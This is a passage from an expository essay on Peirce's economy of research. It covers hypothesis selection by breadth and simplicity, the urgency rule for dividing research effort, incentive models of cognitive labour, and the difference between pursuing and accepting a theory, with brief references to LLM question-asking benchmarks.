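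Newer models still lose many games. Potash (2026), in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, gave six of them between 4 and 1,024 encyclopedia paragraphs, one of which was the secret target. A second copy of the same model saw only the target and answered the questions. The questioner had exactly as many questions as perfect halving requires, so it couldn't make up for an uneven split. The five best models won 95% of games with 4 paragraphs and 55% with 1,024, far above the 1 in 1,024 expected from blind guessing. Each additional question multiplied the chance of winning by about 0.93. The questions did not get noticeably worse in larger games, but there were more of them, so there were more chances for something to go wrong.

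In one game from Potash's pilot, for example, Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, cut 32 paragraphs to 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and ended with the only paragraph that fitted all five answers. It still lost because the copy answering its questions, which had been instructed not to use outside knowledge, said that a Spanish media company was not associated with Europe. In the main experiment, about 62% of the five best models' losses came instead from questions that never separated the target from at least one other paragraph, even though all the answers were correct.

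*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in its own version of twenty questions. Early questions removed most of the uncertainty, but later ones often failed to distinguish the few similar candidates that remained. The questions were only part of the problem, because some models identified the object much more reliably than others when given the same finished dialogue.

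We should be careful about applying these results to research. In Potash's larger games, the two models that sometimes asked whether the title began with a letter in a certain range were also the only ones whose opening questions were worth a full bit of information. Laboratory experiments can't sort hypotheses by the first letter of their names. Huang and colleagues also point out that they treated every question as equally expensive, which is seldom true of experiments.

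### Breadth

Peirce saw breadth as the counterpart of caution. Once we have broken a hypothesis into parts, he advised, we should ask how far each part also explains the same phenomenon in other subjects. His example was the kinetic theory, which holds that a gas consists of small particles in constant motion. It was first proposed to explain Boyle's law, that halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure. Peirce thought physicists had been right to give it little attention at that stage. It became interesting after the discovery that energy is conserved, when it turned out to explain processes that don't reverse themselves, such as friction. The theory treats these as the result of chance among enormous numbers of particles.

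Peirce then recommended finding out whether chance explains all such processes or whether there are several distinct causes. Either answer would save work, provided it didn't take too many resources to find. If there were a single cause, physicists wouldn't have to repeat the same investigation for every process. If there were several, they could trace the consequences of each and use those consequences to tell the causes apart.

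Suppose five phenomena each have one mechanism, and the same eight candidates are equally probable for each. Investigating the phenomena separately, with tests that each rule out about half the remaining candidates, takes 5 × 3 = 15 tests. An inquirer could instead find the first phenomenon's mechanism in 3 tests and then check for it directly in the other four. If all five share that mechanism, the total is 7 tests. Assume for simplicity that otherwise none of the other four has it. The first check then fails, and the inquirer returns to halving the seven candidates left for each phenomenon, for an average total of about 15.4 tests. Trying the broad hypothesis of a shared mechanism saves 8 tests if it succeeds and adds less than half a test on average if it fails. It is therefore worth trying if its probability is more than about 5%.

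This saves effort only if the check takes little effort and one failure is enough to reject the hypothesis. In practice, a mechanism may explain three of five phenomena, and researchers can spend years trying to extend it to the other two.

Breadth also conflicts with caution, because a hypothesis that covers more has more ways to be wrong. If an explanation has an independent 80% chance of holding for each of five phenomena, it has only a 33% chance of holding for all of them. Peirce said only that "one consideration has to be balanced against another." Given these odds, one way to combine breadth and caution may be to propose a broad hypothesis but test it on one phenomenon at a time, so that a failure shows where it stops working.

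The history of the kinetic theory raises a further difficulty for ranking hypotheses by breadth. By Peirce's own account, nobody could have seen how broad the theory was until a separate discovery gave it more to explain, so an inquirer can use only the breadth that is visible at the time. Many philosophers also treat breadth as one of the virtues that make a theory promising, but Peirce's argument from saved work doesn't depend on that view.

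### Incomplexity

Peirce wanted a hypothesis to give a good "leave", the billiards term for the position of the balls after a shot. A good player thinks about that position as well as the shot, and Peirce wanted inquirers to consider how testing one hypothesis would prepare them for the next. Suppose an inquirer suspects, but isn't sure, that a quantity y depends on x according to y = a + bx², where a and b are constants. Peirce advised trying y = cx first, because the residuals (the differences between the measurements and the formula's values) would be easier to interpret.

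He gave no figures for this, but some are easy to construct. Suppose that y really equals x and the measuring instrument slips after the third reading, adding 1 to every later reading. The table gives the readings and the residuals from the best fit of each formula.

| x | Reading of y | Residual from y = cx | Residual from y = a + bx² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.16 | −0.29 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.33 | +0.08 |
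| 3 | 3 | −0.49 | +0.02 |
| 4 | 5 | +0.35 | +0.54 |
| 5 | 6 | +0.18 | −0.36 |

Neither formula is right. The residuals from y = cx fall steadily and then jump between the third and fourth readings, which is where the instrument slipped. The residuals from y = a + bx² are slightly smaller overall (their squares add up to 0.51, against 0.53) but show no obvious pattern, because having two constants to adjust let the formula fit the error caused by the slip and so hide it.

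Peirce's own example was less successful. He supposed that the atomic weights of the elements, in Mendeleev's order, rise by 2½ units at each step from potassium. Most of the first 24 elements came within about 1 unit of this, but later values strayed further, especially those for tellurium and barium, which were each about 6 units too heavy. Peirce took the pattern as a sign that many samples were contaminated with undiscovered heavier elements, although he warned that the hypothesis did not deserve much attention. He was wrong, since modern atomic weights for pure tellurium and barium are almost exactly the ones he had. A good leave, with residuals as easy to read as these, suggests the next hypothesis, but that hypothesis needs testing like any other.

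An incomplex hypothesis need not be likely. Peirce recommended a very simple formula even to inquirers who suspect that a more complicated one would be closer to the truth. Incomplexity is therefore different from naturalness, though the two are easy to confuse. Naturalness is simplicity to the human mind, which Peirce took as a sign of truth.

Statisticians have a third reason to prefer simple formulas. A formula with many adjustable constants can fit the random errors in a small set of measurements and then predict new ones badly. This risk shrinks as measurements accumulate, because the errors average out. Simplicity can still matter with a million measurements, if the inquirer needs to see how a formula fails.

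Some experimental evidence suggests that results which are easy to interpret can be worth more than more informative ones. In *People seek easily interpretable information*, Cheyette, Callaway and colleagues (2023) studied Mastermind, a game in which players look for a hidden code, here four digits from 1 to 4. After each guess, players learn how many digits are right and in the right place, and how many are right but in the wrong place. The most informative first guesses, such as 1123, rule out 88% of codes on average. Guessing 1111 rules out only 67%, but the reply is easy to interpret because it is just the number of 1s in the code.

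In one experiment, 30 people finished code-guessing games that a computer program had begun. When the program had made the most informative guesses, an average of 13.8 codes remained possible, and people needed 6.7 more guesses. When it had chosen guesses with simpler replies, 26.5 codes remained possible, yet people needed only 4.3 more guesses. In another experiment, players chose between the two kinds of guess, and they picked the kind with simpler replies about 55% of the time in their first game and about 74% in their tenth. They seem to have learned which kind of guess they could use.

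This is evidence about simple answers, and only indirectly about simple hypotheses. The advantage also depends on who interprets the result. A computer that lists every code still possible gains more from 1123 than 1111.

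## Dividing effort among several hypotheses

Researchers who can settle each hypothesis with a single test only need to decide which to test first. Most research is more open-ended. Researchers can nearly always make a measurement a little more precise, or put one more person on a theory, but they usually learn less from the extra work than from the work before it. So they also have to decide how much effort to give each problem.

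Peirce addressed this question in his *Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research*, which the Coast Survey published in 1879 and the journal *Operations Research* reprinted in 1967. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, thinks there is a case for calling the *Note* the first modern scientific work in economics, partly because Peirce compared the value of a little more of one thing with that of a little more of another, which is now a standard method.

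### Usefulness, cost and urgency

Peirce measured how well we know a quantity by its probable error, r, the margin that the actual error has an even chance of exceeding. If a distance is measured as 100 metres with a probable error of 2 metres, there is an even chance that the true distance lies between 98 and 102 metres. Precision, s, is 1/r.

People who act on uncertain knowledge have to do more than is necessary, as when an engineer who is unsure of a load adds extra steel. Better knowledge is useful because it reduces this waste. Peirce took the waste to be proportional to √(a + r²), where r is the uncertainty that research would reduce and a is a constant that we can read as the squared uncertainty from all other sources. He used this form because independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Reducing r slightly is then worth h × r/√(a + r²) per unit of reduction,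 where h measures how much is at stake.

If the other uncertainties are small compared with r, this is close to h. If they are large, it is much smaller, and further precision is hardly worth having. In *The Evaluation of Exactitude*, Peirce illustrated the second case with the humorist John Phoenix's spoof survey of the route from San Francisco to the Mission of Dolores. Phoenix relied on a driver's guess for one part of the distance and measured the other with absurd precision at great expense. Suppose the guess had a probable error of 100 metres and the measurement one of 10 metres. The probable error of the total would be √(100² + 10²) = 100.5 metres. Eliminating the measurement error would reduce this by half a metre, while halving the error of the guess would reduce it by nearly 50.

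Averaging n independent observations divides the probable error r by √n, so halving r takes four times as many observations. The total cost therefore grows with the square of the precision s. Peirce wrote the cost of a small increase in precision as ks per unit, where k measures how expensive the subject is, which makes the total cost ks²/2. He knew that observations often share expenses, which makes extra ones cheaper, and share errors, which makes them less informative, but he supposed that these two effects would balance in the long run. This was optimistic. In his own pendulum experiments, more swings on the same rocking tripod would have repeated the same error.

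Urgency is the ratio of the usefulness of a small gain in knowledge to its cost. Since s = 1/r, reducing r by a small amount dr raises the precision by dr/r². The usefulness of this step is h × r/√(a + r²) × dr and its cost is k/r × dr/r², so

urgency = (h/k) × r⁴/√(a + r²).

Peirce's rule is to spend on the most urgent problem first. This reduces its r and hence its urgency, until it is no more urgent than the next problem. The inquirer then works on both at rates that keep their urgencies equal, until a third problem is equally urgent, and so on. The urgencies should be kept equal because, if one problem were more urgent than another, moving a dollar from the other to it would produce a net gain. For two problems, Peirce drew the budget as a horizontal line, with one urgency curve starting from the left end and the other from the right. The point where the curves cross shows how to divide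 the money.

He repeated the rule without the algebra in *Economy of Research*, where he added that some subjects may not be worth investigating at all. An inquirer can use equal urgency to divide a budget, but has to compare the expected gain with the cost to decide whether to spend it.

### Why ignorance counts for more than cost

When a is negligible, the formula reduces to (h/k) × r³. Doubling the stakes then doubles the urgency and doubling k halves it, but doubling the probable error multiplies it by eight. When a is large, that last factor rises to nearly sixteen. Peirce therefore wrote in *Science and Philosophy* that our ignorance of a question has between three and four times the economic importance of its value or its cost.

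Two of these powers of r come from converting precision into error, because a small gain in precision removes a lot of error when the error is large. The third arises because early observations take little effort. The possible fourth comes from usefulness, which falls as r falls when other uncertainties dominate.

Suppose that a is negligible and h = 1 for two problems. Problem A has r = 2 and k = 4, so its urgency is 8/4 = 2. Problem B has r = 1 and k = 1, so its urgency is 1. A should be worked on first, even though precision costs four times as much for A as for B. A's urgency falls to 1 when r³ = 4, so r is about 1.59. Reducing r from 2 to 1.59 costs 2 × (1/1.59² − 1/2²), or about 0.29, and removes 0.41 of error. The same money would have removed only 0.21 from B.

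From then on, the inquirer works on both and puts about 61% of each further sum into A. The table compares four ways of spending a total of 2 units, starting from the original errors.

| How the inquirer spends 2 units | Error removed from A | Error removed from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on B | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| All on A | 1.11 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 1 unit on each | 0.85 | 0.42 | 1.27 |
| Equal urgency: 1.34 on A, 0.66 on B | 0.96 | 0.34 | 1.30 |

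An even split is less than 3% worse than the best one, while putting all the effort into A is 15% worse and putting it all into B is 58% worse. This small loss is reassuring because nobody knows these quantities exactly. Urgency is also easy to misjudge, since the formula compounds any error in r three or four times. Overestimating r by 26% is enough to double a problem's apparent urgency.

### New money and new fields

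In this model, urgency is highest at the start of an inquiry. If a is negligible, quadrupling the total spent on a problem reduces its urgency to an eighth. Peirce's example was chemistry. Wollaston had made major discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea-tray, but Peirce thought that by 1879 a thousand chemists with the most elaborate equipment could not produce results of comparable interest.

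In later notes, also in *Science and Philosophy*, he concluded that anyone with an unrestricted research fund should continue existing research for as long as its trained people, instruments and premises last. But new money should mainly go to opening new fields, because they will probably be more profitable and will certainly stay profitable for longer.

Peirce's advice suits a large fund better than a small one, because starting on a new problem has a cost. He mentioned initial expenses in 1879 but left them out of his formula. Suppose that A and B have both reached an urgency of 1 when someone proposes a new problem, C, with r = 3 and k = 20. Its urgency is 27/20 = 1.35, so by the formula it should get all the money at first. If only 1 unit of new money is available, however, C is worth starting only if the initial expense is less than about 0.36. With 10 units, it is worth starting even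 if the initial expense is 7.4, because if all 10 went to A and B, the last of that money would yield little.

Particle physics has an example of high starting costs. In *Pursuitworthy Experiments*, Fischer (2026) lists continuity with existing practice as one of the features that keep an experiment cheap. He cites Myers, who blamed the failure of the Superconducting Super Collider, an American accelerator, largely on its location in Texas, which had no existing accelerators and poor infrastructure.

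Peirce later abandoned the smooth curves of 1879. He wrote that the first steps out of "dense ignorance" cost more than they bring in, and that the returns then rise to a maximum before they fall. He also thought the usefulness of small advances declines in a jagged line. Lord Rayleigh's slight improvement in the measured density of nitrogen was suddenly very useful because it led to the discovery of argon. Under the 1879 formula, measuring a well-studied gas to another decimal place would have been among the last work to fund.

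### From measurements to hypotheses

In the 1879 Note, Peirce discusses collecting data but not choosing between hypotheses. His practical example is a reversible pendulum, which can swing from either end. He asks how to divide a fixed amount of time between swinging it with the heavy end down and with the heavy end up. In the simplest case, the time in each position should be proportional to the distance between the support and the pendulum's centre of mass. If these distances are 70 and 30 centimetres, the pendulum should spend 70% of the time with its heavy end down. An equal split would take 16% longer to reach the same precision.

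Bokulich, in *The Geodetic & Metrological Roots of C.S. Peirce's Pragmatism*, stresses the close connection between Peirce's work in geodesy and the science of measurement. *On "The Economy of Research"* (2018) takes a wider view of his economy of research, which it says covers both collecting data and choosing and testing hypotheses. That is right for his work as a whole, but we can't simply apply his formula for measurements to hypotheses. More effort gradually reduces the probable error of a measurement, but a hypothesis is either true or false and has no probable error to reduce. The third and fourth powers of r came from averaging repeated observations, so they don't apply to hypotheses. The equal-urgency rule does apply, provided each extra bit of effort on a hypothesis gains less than the one before.

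Peirce also considered how one inquiry affects the value of another. He wrote in *Economy of Research* that if two kinds of knowledge can replace each other, each deserves less investigation than it would alone. Two kinds that are useful only in combination deserve more nearly equal treatment, as in Phoenix's survey. Rival hypotheses have features of both cases. Establishing one makes work on the others unnecessary, but until then the failure of one raises the probability of the rest.

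Even a single question may call for more than one approach. In the Note, Peirce imagined two methods of measuring the same quantity. Averaging repeated measurements reduces each method's accidental error but not its constant error. If both methods reduce accidental error equally well for the money, the amount spent on each should be inversely proportional to the square of its constant error, so a method with twice the constant error of the other should still get a fifth of the money.

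### Several hypotheses in one head

In the 1890s, the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin gave a psychological reason for dividing effort. Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, quotes his warning that scientists who offer an explanation become as fond of it as a parent is of a child, and begin pressing the facts to fit it. Chamberlin's remedy was to develop several explanations at once, a method he called multiple working hypotheses, which "distributes the effort and divides the affections". If he was right, a scientist should spend some time on rival hypotheses even when one looks by far the most urgent, because that judgement may come from fondness.

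Platt combined this with a procedure he called strong inference. Scientists should list alternative hypotheses, devise an experiment whose possible results would each exclude at least one of them, carry it out cleanly, and repeat the process with the hypotheses that remain. For example, once Watson and Crick proposed that DNA has two strands, biologists could ask whether the strands stay together or separate when a cell divides. Meselson and Stahl labelled the strands by density and showed that they separate. According to Platt, visitors to the Cambridge laboratory where Crick worked often found the blackboards covered with trees of such alternatives.

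Platt believed that this habit was the main reason molecular biology and high-energy physics were advancing faster than other fields. His evidence is thin, because he chose celebrated successes and did not count the laboratories that used the same method and got nowhere. Molecular biology was also young, so under Peirce's model we would expect rapid progress there whatever method its scientists used. It would be more convincing to compare laboratories in the same field that wrote out their alternatives with those that did not.

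The procedure is still good advice when one experiment can decide between the rival hypotheses, since there is then little effort to divide. Dividing effort matters more when each hypothesis needs months or years of separate work before anyone can tell whether it will succeed.

### Ten testers

Suppose that exactly one of two hypotheses is true, A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and that ten people can work on them. Nobody can establish the false hypothesis, but each person working on the true one has an independent 30% chance of establishing it, so the probability that at least one of n people working on it will succeed is 1 − 0.7ⁿ.

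If all ten work on A, the chance of success is 0.7 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) = 68%. The best division is six on A and four on B, which raises the chance to 0.7 × (1 − 0.7⁶) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7⁴) = 85%.

We can find this division by adding people one at a time. The first person on A adds 21 percentage points to the chance of success, the second 14.7 and the third 10.3. A fourth would add 7.2, while the first person on B adds 9, so the fourth person should go to B. Continuing this way puts six people on A and four on B. This is Peirce's equal-urgency rule, applied to whole people instead of small sums of money.

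A researcher working alone with time for ten attempts should divide them in the same way. Blackwell's rule for searches that may overlook the object gives three attempts on A, one on B, and then alternating attempts for the remaining six, for a total of six on A and four on B. When tests are fallible, choosing which hypothesis to test next also determines how much effort each one gets.

Someone in charge of a team of ten, or of ten AI agents auditing a model in parallel, can assign six to A and four to B. Scientists mostly choose for themselves, and if ten of them each pick the likelier hypothesis, they will all work on A.

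### What makes people spread out

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines that at noon on 23 April 1787 an experiment by Lavoisier lowered the probability of the phlogiston theory, which held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, from 0.51 to 0.49. If every chemist followed the better-supported theory, they would all switch theories as soon as they heard the news, although the probability had barely changed. The community would do better if some chemists were slower to recognize the change and kept working on the phlogiston theory in the meantime.

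Kitcher argues that telling chemists they can work on a theory without believing it is not enough to divide their effort, because a person who only wants to hold true beliefs still has reason to work on the likeliest theory. Choosing the less likely one makes sense for someone who cares whether the community succeeds and knows that others are already working on the favourite.

Less noble motives can have the same effect. Peirce wrote in the Note that when people do research for personal distinction, "the economics of the problem are entirely different." Kitcher worked out how they differ. Suppose that whoever makes the discovery wins a prize, and that everyone working on the successful approach is equally likely to win it. If all ten testers work on A, each has a 6.8% chance of the prize. The first to move to B would have a 9% chance, so someone who wants the prize will move. A second person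 also gains by moving, but a third would not. The ten settle with eight on A and two on B, which raises the group's chance of success from 68% to 81%.

| How the testers choose | On A | On B | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes the likelier hypothesis | 10 | 0 | 68% |
| Everyone seeks the prize | 8 | 2 | 81% |
| Each independently has a 70% chance of preferring A | 7 on average | 3 on average | 82% |
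| Even split | 5 | 5 | 83% |
| Best assignment | 6 | 4 | 85% |

The prize leaves A overcrowded because it rewards people for joining a group likely to win, whether or not they improve its chances. With eight people on A, each has an 8.2% chance of the prize, but the eighth adds only 1.7 percentage points to the chance that anyone succeeds. A third person on B would add 4.4 points but would have only a 6.6% chance of the prize.

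Ambition can also fail completely when an approach needs a minimum number of people. Suppose that one person working on B can achieve nothing, while two or more succeed at the usual rate. If all ten start on A, nobody gains by switching to B alone, so they all stay. If two moved together, each would have a 7.7% chance of the prize instead of 6.8%. Kitcher therefore sees some use in laboratory directors who can take their students with them when they change their minds.

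Strevens developed this line of thought in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). The priority rule is the custom of giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. Strevens argues that we should understand the rule as a way to allocate people among research programmes, and that it is especially well suited to allocating them efficiently.

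The argument assumes that announced discoveries are genuine. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) objects that Kitcher's and Strevens's defence of the rule relies on strong assumptions about whether others get the same result when they repeat the work. Suppose that each of the ten testers has a 5% chance of seeming to establish the false hypothesis if they work on it. If all ten work on A, there is a 12% chance that someone announces a false discovery. If they split six and four, the chance rises to 21%, because at least four people are always working on the false hypothesis. Dividing the work therefore makes checking more valuable, but a reward for being first gives people little reason to check.

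Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, question the rule on different grounds. They argue that, given how news of discoveries spreads through a community, the rule does not seem to reward scientists fairly for the benefits they produce, and can put some of them at a disadvantage. A discoverer whom few people listen to may lose the credit to someone better connected. If scientists expect this, the prize will not attract them to neglected hypotheses as Kitcher's calculation requires.

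Incentives may not be necessary if scientists already disagree. The third row of the table describes ten people who ignore the prize and each other but differ in their judgement of A and B. On average they do slightly better than the prize-seekers. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of the main models, also traces many of the benefits of dividing the work to differences among the people who do it. In the simulations in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009), some scientists were followers, who built on approaches that others had tried, and some were mavericks, who avoided them. The mavericks made the followers more productive too.

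Kevin Zollman models how differences of opinion tend to disappear as people share their results. His simulated scientists hear only from the colleagues they are linked to, and use whichever of two methods looks better on the results they know about. Communities with fewer links tend to take longer to agree, but they settle on the better method more often, because an early run of bad luck with it does not discourage everyone at once.

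Research groups that work separately are less likely to all abandon a good idea, but more likely to have at least one group persist with a bad one. Suppose a standard treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one would cure 60%. Two groups each try the new treatment on ten patients and abandon it if fewer than half recover. Each group has a 17% chance of wrongly abandoning it, but the chance that both do is only 2.8%. If they pool their results and decide together by the same rule, the chance is 13%. If the new treatment would cure only 40%, at least one of the separate groups persists with it 60% of the time, compared with 24% for groups that pool their results. Keeping groups apart is worthwhile only if losing a good idea would do more harm than working on a bad one for longer.

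## Working on a theory without accepting it

When researchers divide their effort among rival hypotheses, some spend months or years on one that the evidence does not favour. This seems to go against good scientific practice, which is to rely on theories that have passed demanding tests. But a new theory has passed few tests, and if scientists used only well-supported theories, no new theory could gain support. Rachel and Larry Laudan (1989), in *Dominance and the disunity of method*, call this the problem of innovation.

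Raising or lowering the standard for taking up a new theory would not help if everyone still shared it. Nyrup (2017), in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, describes the problem as the historian of science Thomas Kuhn saw it. If the standard were low, scientists would pursue each attractive new idea without giving defenders of the established theory time to respond, but nobody would try anything new if it were high.

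The Laudans' solution is that scientists do not all use the same standards, so a new theory can win over a few of them long before it satisfies the rest. Larry Laudan had given a different answer in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), that each scientist should use one standard to decide which theory to accept and another to decide which to work on.

### Discovery, justification and the missing decision

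Philosophers had lacked a category for the decision to work on a theory, largely because of a distinction Hans Reichenbach drew in the 1930s. At a conference in Prague in 1934, he argued about induction with Otto Neurath, who held that no systematic rules could settle the choice between theories that fit the evidence equally well. Reichenbach conceded that there are no rules for finding a theory, just as there are none for guessing a riddle. But he insisted that defending a theory in public follows rules, which philosophers can study.

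By 1938 Reichenbach was calling these the context of discovery and the context of justification, and their meaning had shifted. Justification now meant the ideal argument that a philosopher could reconstruct from the evidence. He left everything else about how scientists came to their theories to psychologists and historians. As Laudan points out, Reichenbach was separating two kinds of account of the same episode, not two successive stages of research.

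The decision to work on a theory doesn't fit neatly into either discovery or justification. Scientists make it before most of the evidence is in, so the evidence can't fully justify it. Yet they also argue about it and criticise each other's reasons, as they wouldn't if it were only a guess. Reichenbach recognised that Einstein's theory of gravitation had been a great achievement even before astronomers confirmed it, and he explained this by saying that the known facts already pointed to the theory. But he assigned the analogies that had guided Schrödinger towards quantum mechanics to discovery, and declined to analyse them. On his view, a reason for working on a theory had to be either a small piece of evidence for its truth or of no interest to philosophers.

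In 1962 Kuhn described the decision to work on a new theory, but he did not separate it from belief in the theory. He wrote that scientists who take up a new approach early must often do so "in defiance of the evidence", on faith that it will solve problems that neither side can yet solve. Critics took this to mean that science was irrational. Šešelja and Straßer, in *Kuhn and the Question of Pursuit Worthiness*, argue that such passages are about which approach should guide future research. On this reading the passages are much less alarming, because a theory can be sensible to work on while the evidence still favours its rival.

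### What acceptance and pursuit involve

A person who accepts a theory believes that it is the best explanation available and that its observable consequences are correct. Scientific realists who accept a theory also believe that it is at least roughly true and that the things it describes exist. Realist or not, anyone who accepts a theory is willing to use it as a premise.

Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, quote the philosopher Peter Achinstein's list of activities involved in pursuing a hypothesis. The list includes making the hypothesis precise, testing its consequences, connecting it with other hypotheses, and trying it out in new areas. Achinstein deliberately left out believing the hypothesis, thinking it probable, and even thinking it more probable than before. A scientist can therefore alternate between working on two incompatible theories, as Laudan noted,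 although accepting both would be contradictory.

Many nineteenth-century chemists worked with John Dalton's atomic theory without accepting it. Whitt (1990), in *Theory Pursuit*, reports that Edward Frankland refused to accept the theory as true but went on using it "as a useful ladder". Jacob Berzelius did extensive work on atomic weights while drawing attention to the theory's difficulties, because he thought they would throw light on the subject. Chemists could also decide not to pursue a theory. In the 1880s, van 't Hoff compared the kinetic theory of gases to a poor investment, one that barely yielded the 4% interest then current. Peirce, who admired the same theory for its breadth, would have disagreed, but both men were judging it by what further work would produce.

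Barseghyan and Shaw (2017) distinguish a third stance, using a theory in practical applications. Engineers use Newton's theory of gravity to design bridges although physicists accept Einstein's, and few of those engineers are trying to develop Newton's theory further.

### Laudan's rule and Dalton's atoms

Laudan applied his two standards to research traditions, families of theories that share basic assumptions and methods. He argued that scientists should accept the tradition that has solved the most significant problems, but that it is always rational to pursue one that is solving problems faster than its rivals.

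His example was Dalton's atomic theory. When Dalton proposed it in the early nineteenth century, most chemists explained reactions by elective affinities, the tendencies of substances to combine more readily with some substances than with others. Affinity theory had been gathering support for a century and could explain many reactions. Dalton supposed instead that each element consists of atoms with a characteristic weight. If so, elements should combine in fixed proportions by weight, and when two elements form more than one compound, the proportions should be simple multiples of each other. For example, a given weight of carbon combines with twice as much oxygen in carbon dioxide as in carbon monoxide.

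The atomic theory gave chemists something definite to do, since they could weigh the ingredients of compounds and work out the relative weights of the atoms. But the theory also had serious problems. The calculation required knowing how many atoms of each kind a compound contains, which nobody could observe. An oxygen atom weighs about 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom if water has one hydrogen atom for each oxygen atom, and about 16 times as much if it has two.

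Suppose, using invented numbers, that affinity theory had solved 200 problems in a century but only 5 in the last ten years, while atomism had solved 15 in its first ten years. A chemist would have reason to accept affinity theory, because it had solved more problems in total, but to work on atomism, because it had recently solved 1.5 problems a year compared with affinity theory's 0.5.

Under Laudan's rule, as under Peirce's rule of equal urgency, researchers choose a line of research by what more work would add rather than by what it has already achieved. Fischer gives another reason to take Laudan's rule seriously. When researchers in a field solve problems quickly, new ones tend to arise quickly, so a newcomer can hope to find some that are still easy. In a field that has made no significant advance for a long time, others have probably solved the easy problems already.

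### What a track record leaves out

Laudan's rule explains why researchers join work on a theory that is already progressing quickly, but not why the first ones start, so it leaves the problem of innovation unsolved. Before anyone works on a theory, no problems have been solved and no time has been spent, so its rate of progress is 0/0, which is undefined. Atomism could show a high rate of progress only after some chemists had worked on it, and those chemists had no rate to guide them.

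A short record is a poor guide to how quickly a theory solves problems. Suppose a new theory has solved three problems in two years, while its established rival reliably solves one a year. The new theory seems 50% faster, but if solutions arrive at random, a theory that averages one a year would solve three or more in two years about 32% of the time.

A long record has a different weakness, since past rates of progress need not continue. Physicists discovered the Higgs boson in 2012 and then searched for further new particles for more than a decade without conclusive findings. Advocates of a larger collider have to explain this poor record. But the new machine would reach higher energies, and failing to find particles at lower energies is only weak evidence about what exists at higher ones. As Fischer also notes, the assessment depends on the period considered. Particle physics seems to have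 made little empirical progress recently, but it has been highly successful over a period that includes the twentieth century. Laudan did not say which period to use.

Finally, the rate depends on how many people are working. Suppose 400 chemists solve 40 problems a year in one tradition while 10 chemists solve 6 in another. The first tradition has the higher rate, but its chemists average only 0.1 problems each a year, compared with 0.6 in the second. Dividing by the number of people removes the most obvious unfairness to neglected theories, but a chemist thinking of joining needs to know how much one more person would add, not the average. If the ten have already solved the easy problems, an eleventh may add very little.

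Laudan remarked that new traditions usually bring new techniques, which are likely to solve problems in the short run. That is a sensible reason for working on a new theory, but it relies on expected progress rather than a measurement of past progress. Ernan McMullin and Laurie Anne Whitt looked for signs of promise in theories themselves, while Paul Feyerabend doubted that anyone could judge promise beforehand.

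The rate of progress is best treated as one piece of evidence among others about future returns. It is most useful to someone deciding whether to join or leave work that is well under way and whose methods and equipment are not about to change.

### Promising theories that were not acceptable

In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that bacteria cause peptic ulcers, sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. Much of the research at the time favoured the rival theory that excess acid caused them, so doctors had good reason not to accept the new one. But if it was right, antibiotics might cure patients who would otherwise need acid-reducing drugs for years. Researchers could also test it by looking for the bacteria in tissue samples and checking whether ulcers returned after treatment. In *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, Fleisher uses the case as an example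 of pursuit and credits the idea to Zollman, who ran simulations in which scientists sometimes abandoned the better method too soon.

Marshall swallowed a culture of the bacteria in 1984 and developed an inflamed stomach. This was better evidence that the bacteria could cause inflammation than that they caused ulcers, so the experiment was a step in pursuing the theory that they cause ulcers and did not settle whether to accept it. Later trials with antibiotics did much more to persuade doctors.

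Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, points out that when Copernicus began working on a Sun-centred astronomy, there was no such system that he could have judged better than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one. Copernicus disliked Ptolemy's equants, off-centre points from which the planets' motion would look uniform, but disliking a theory is not enough to justify leaving it when there is nothing better. According to Lichtenstein, Copernicus also had to judge that more revision was unlikely to make the old astronomy both simpler and more accurate, and that he might do better by starting from a different arrangement. Both are judgements about what future work would achieve.

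Lichtenstein relies partly on the preface to Copernicus's book of 1543. Copernicus wrote it after decades of work on the theory, when he was trying to persuade readers, so it is weaker evidence of why he had started. The behaviour of later astronomers supports the argument better. Like Copernicus's followers, Tycho Brahe and a group at Wittenberg admired the theory's way of doing without equants, but they tried to build it into systems with the Earth at the centre.

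Astronomers also generally agreed that a moving Earth conflicted with Aristotle's physics, in which heavy things fall towards the centre of the universe. Copernicus suggested that gravity was instead a tendency of matter to gather into a globe. Kepler developed a related idea, and Galileo worked on a theory of motion consistent with a moving Earth. The conflict counted against accepting the theory, but it also gave people a well-defined problem to work on. Lichtenstein concludes that a specific weakness can attract scientists to a theory if they see enough merit in the rest of it.

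### An accepted theory with little left to do

A theory can also be acceptable without being worth much further work. Fischer describes how the philosopher Thomas Nickles compared two celebrated solutions to old problems. David Hilbert's work on invariants, the quantities that stay the same when we rewrite an algebraic expression in new variables, ended a research programme. Watson and Crick's structure for DNA started a new field because it suggested how cells copy their genes.

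Nickles's contrast holds for the questions Hilbert answered, but not for the methods he used. Mathematicians went on to use those methods widely in algebra, and they revived the study of invariants in the twentieth century. When a theory is called finished, this may therefore mean only that its original questions have been answered.

### Is pursuit just a lower bar?

Many philosophers have assumed that a reason to pursue a theory is a weak reason to accept it. Wesley Salmon argued in 1967 that analogy and symmetry can make a hypothesis plausible enough to test, and he treated this plausibility as the hypothesis's probability before testing. On this view, pursuit and acceptance both depend on how probable a theory is, but pursuit requires a lower probability.

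The view is partly right. Duerr and Fischer agree that scientists deciding what to pursue may use analogies and rules of thumb that are far too weak to establish a theory, and that early empirical success is a good reason to continue. Evidence surely bears on whether work on a theory will succeed.

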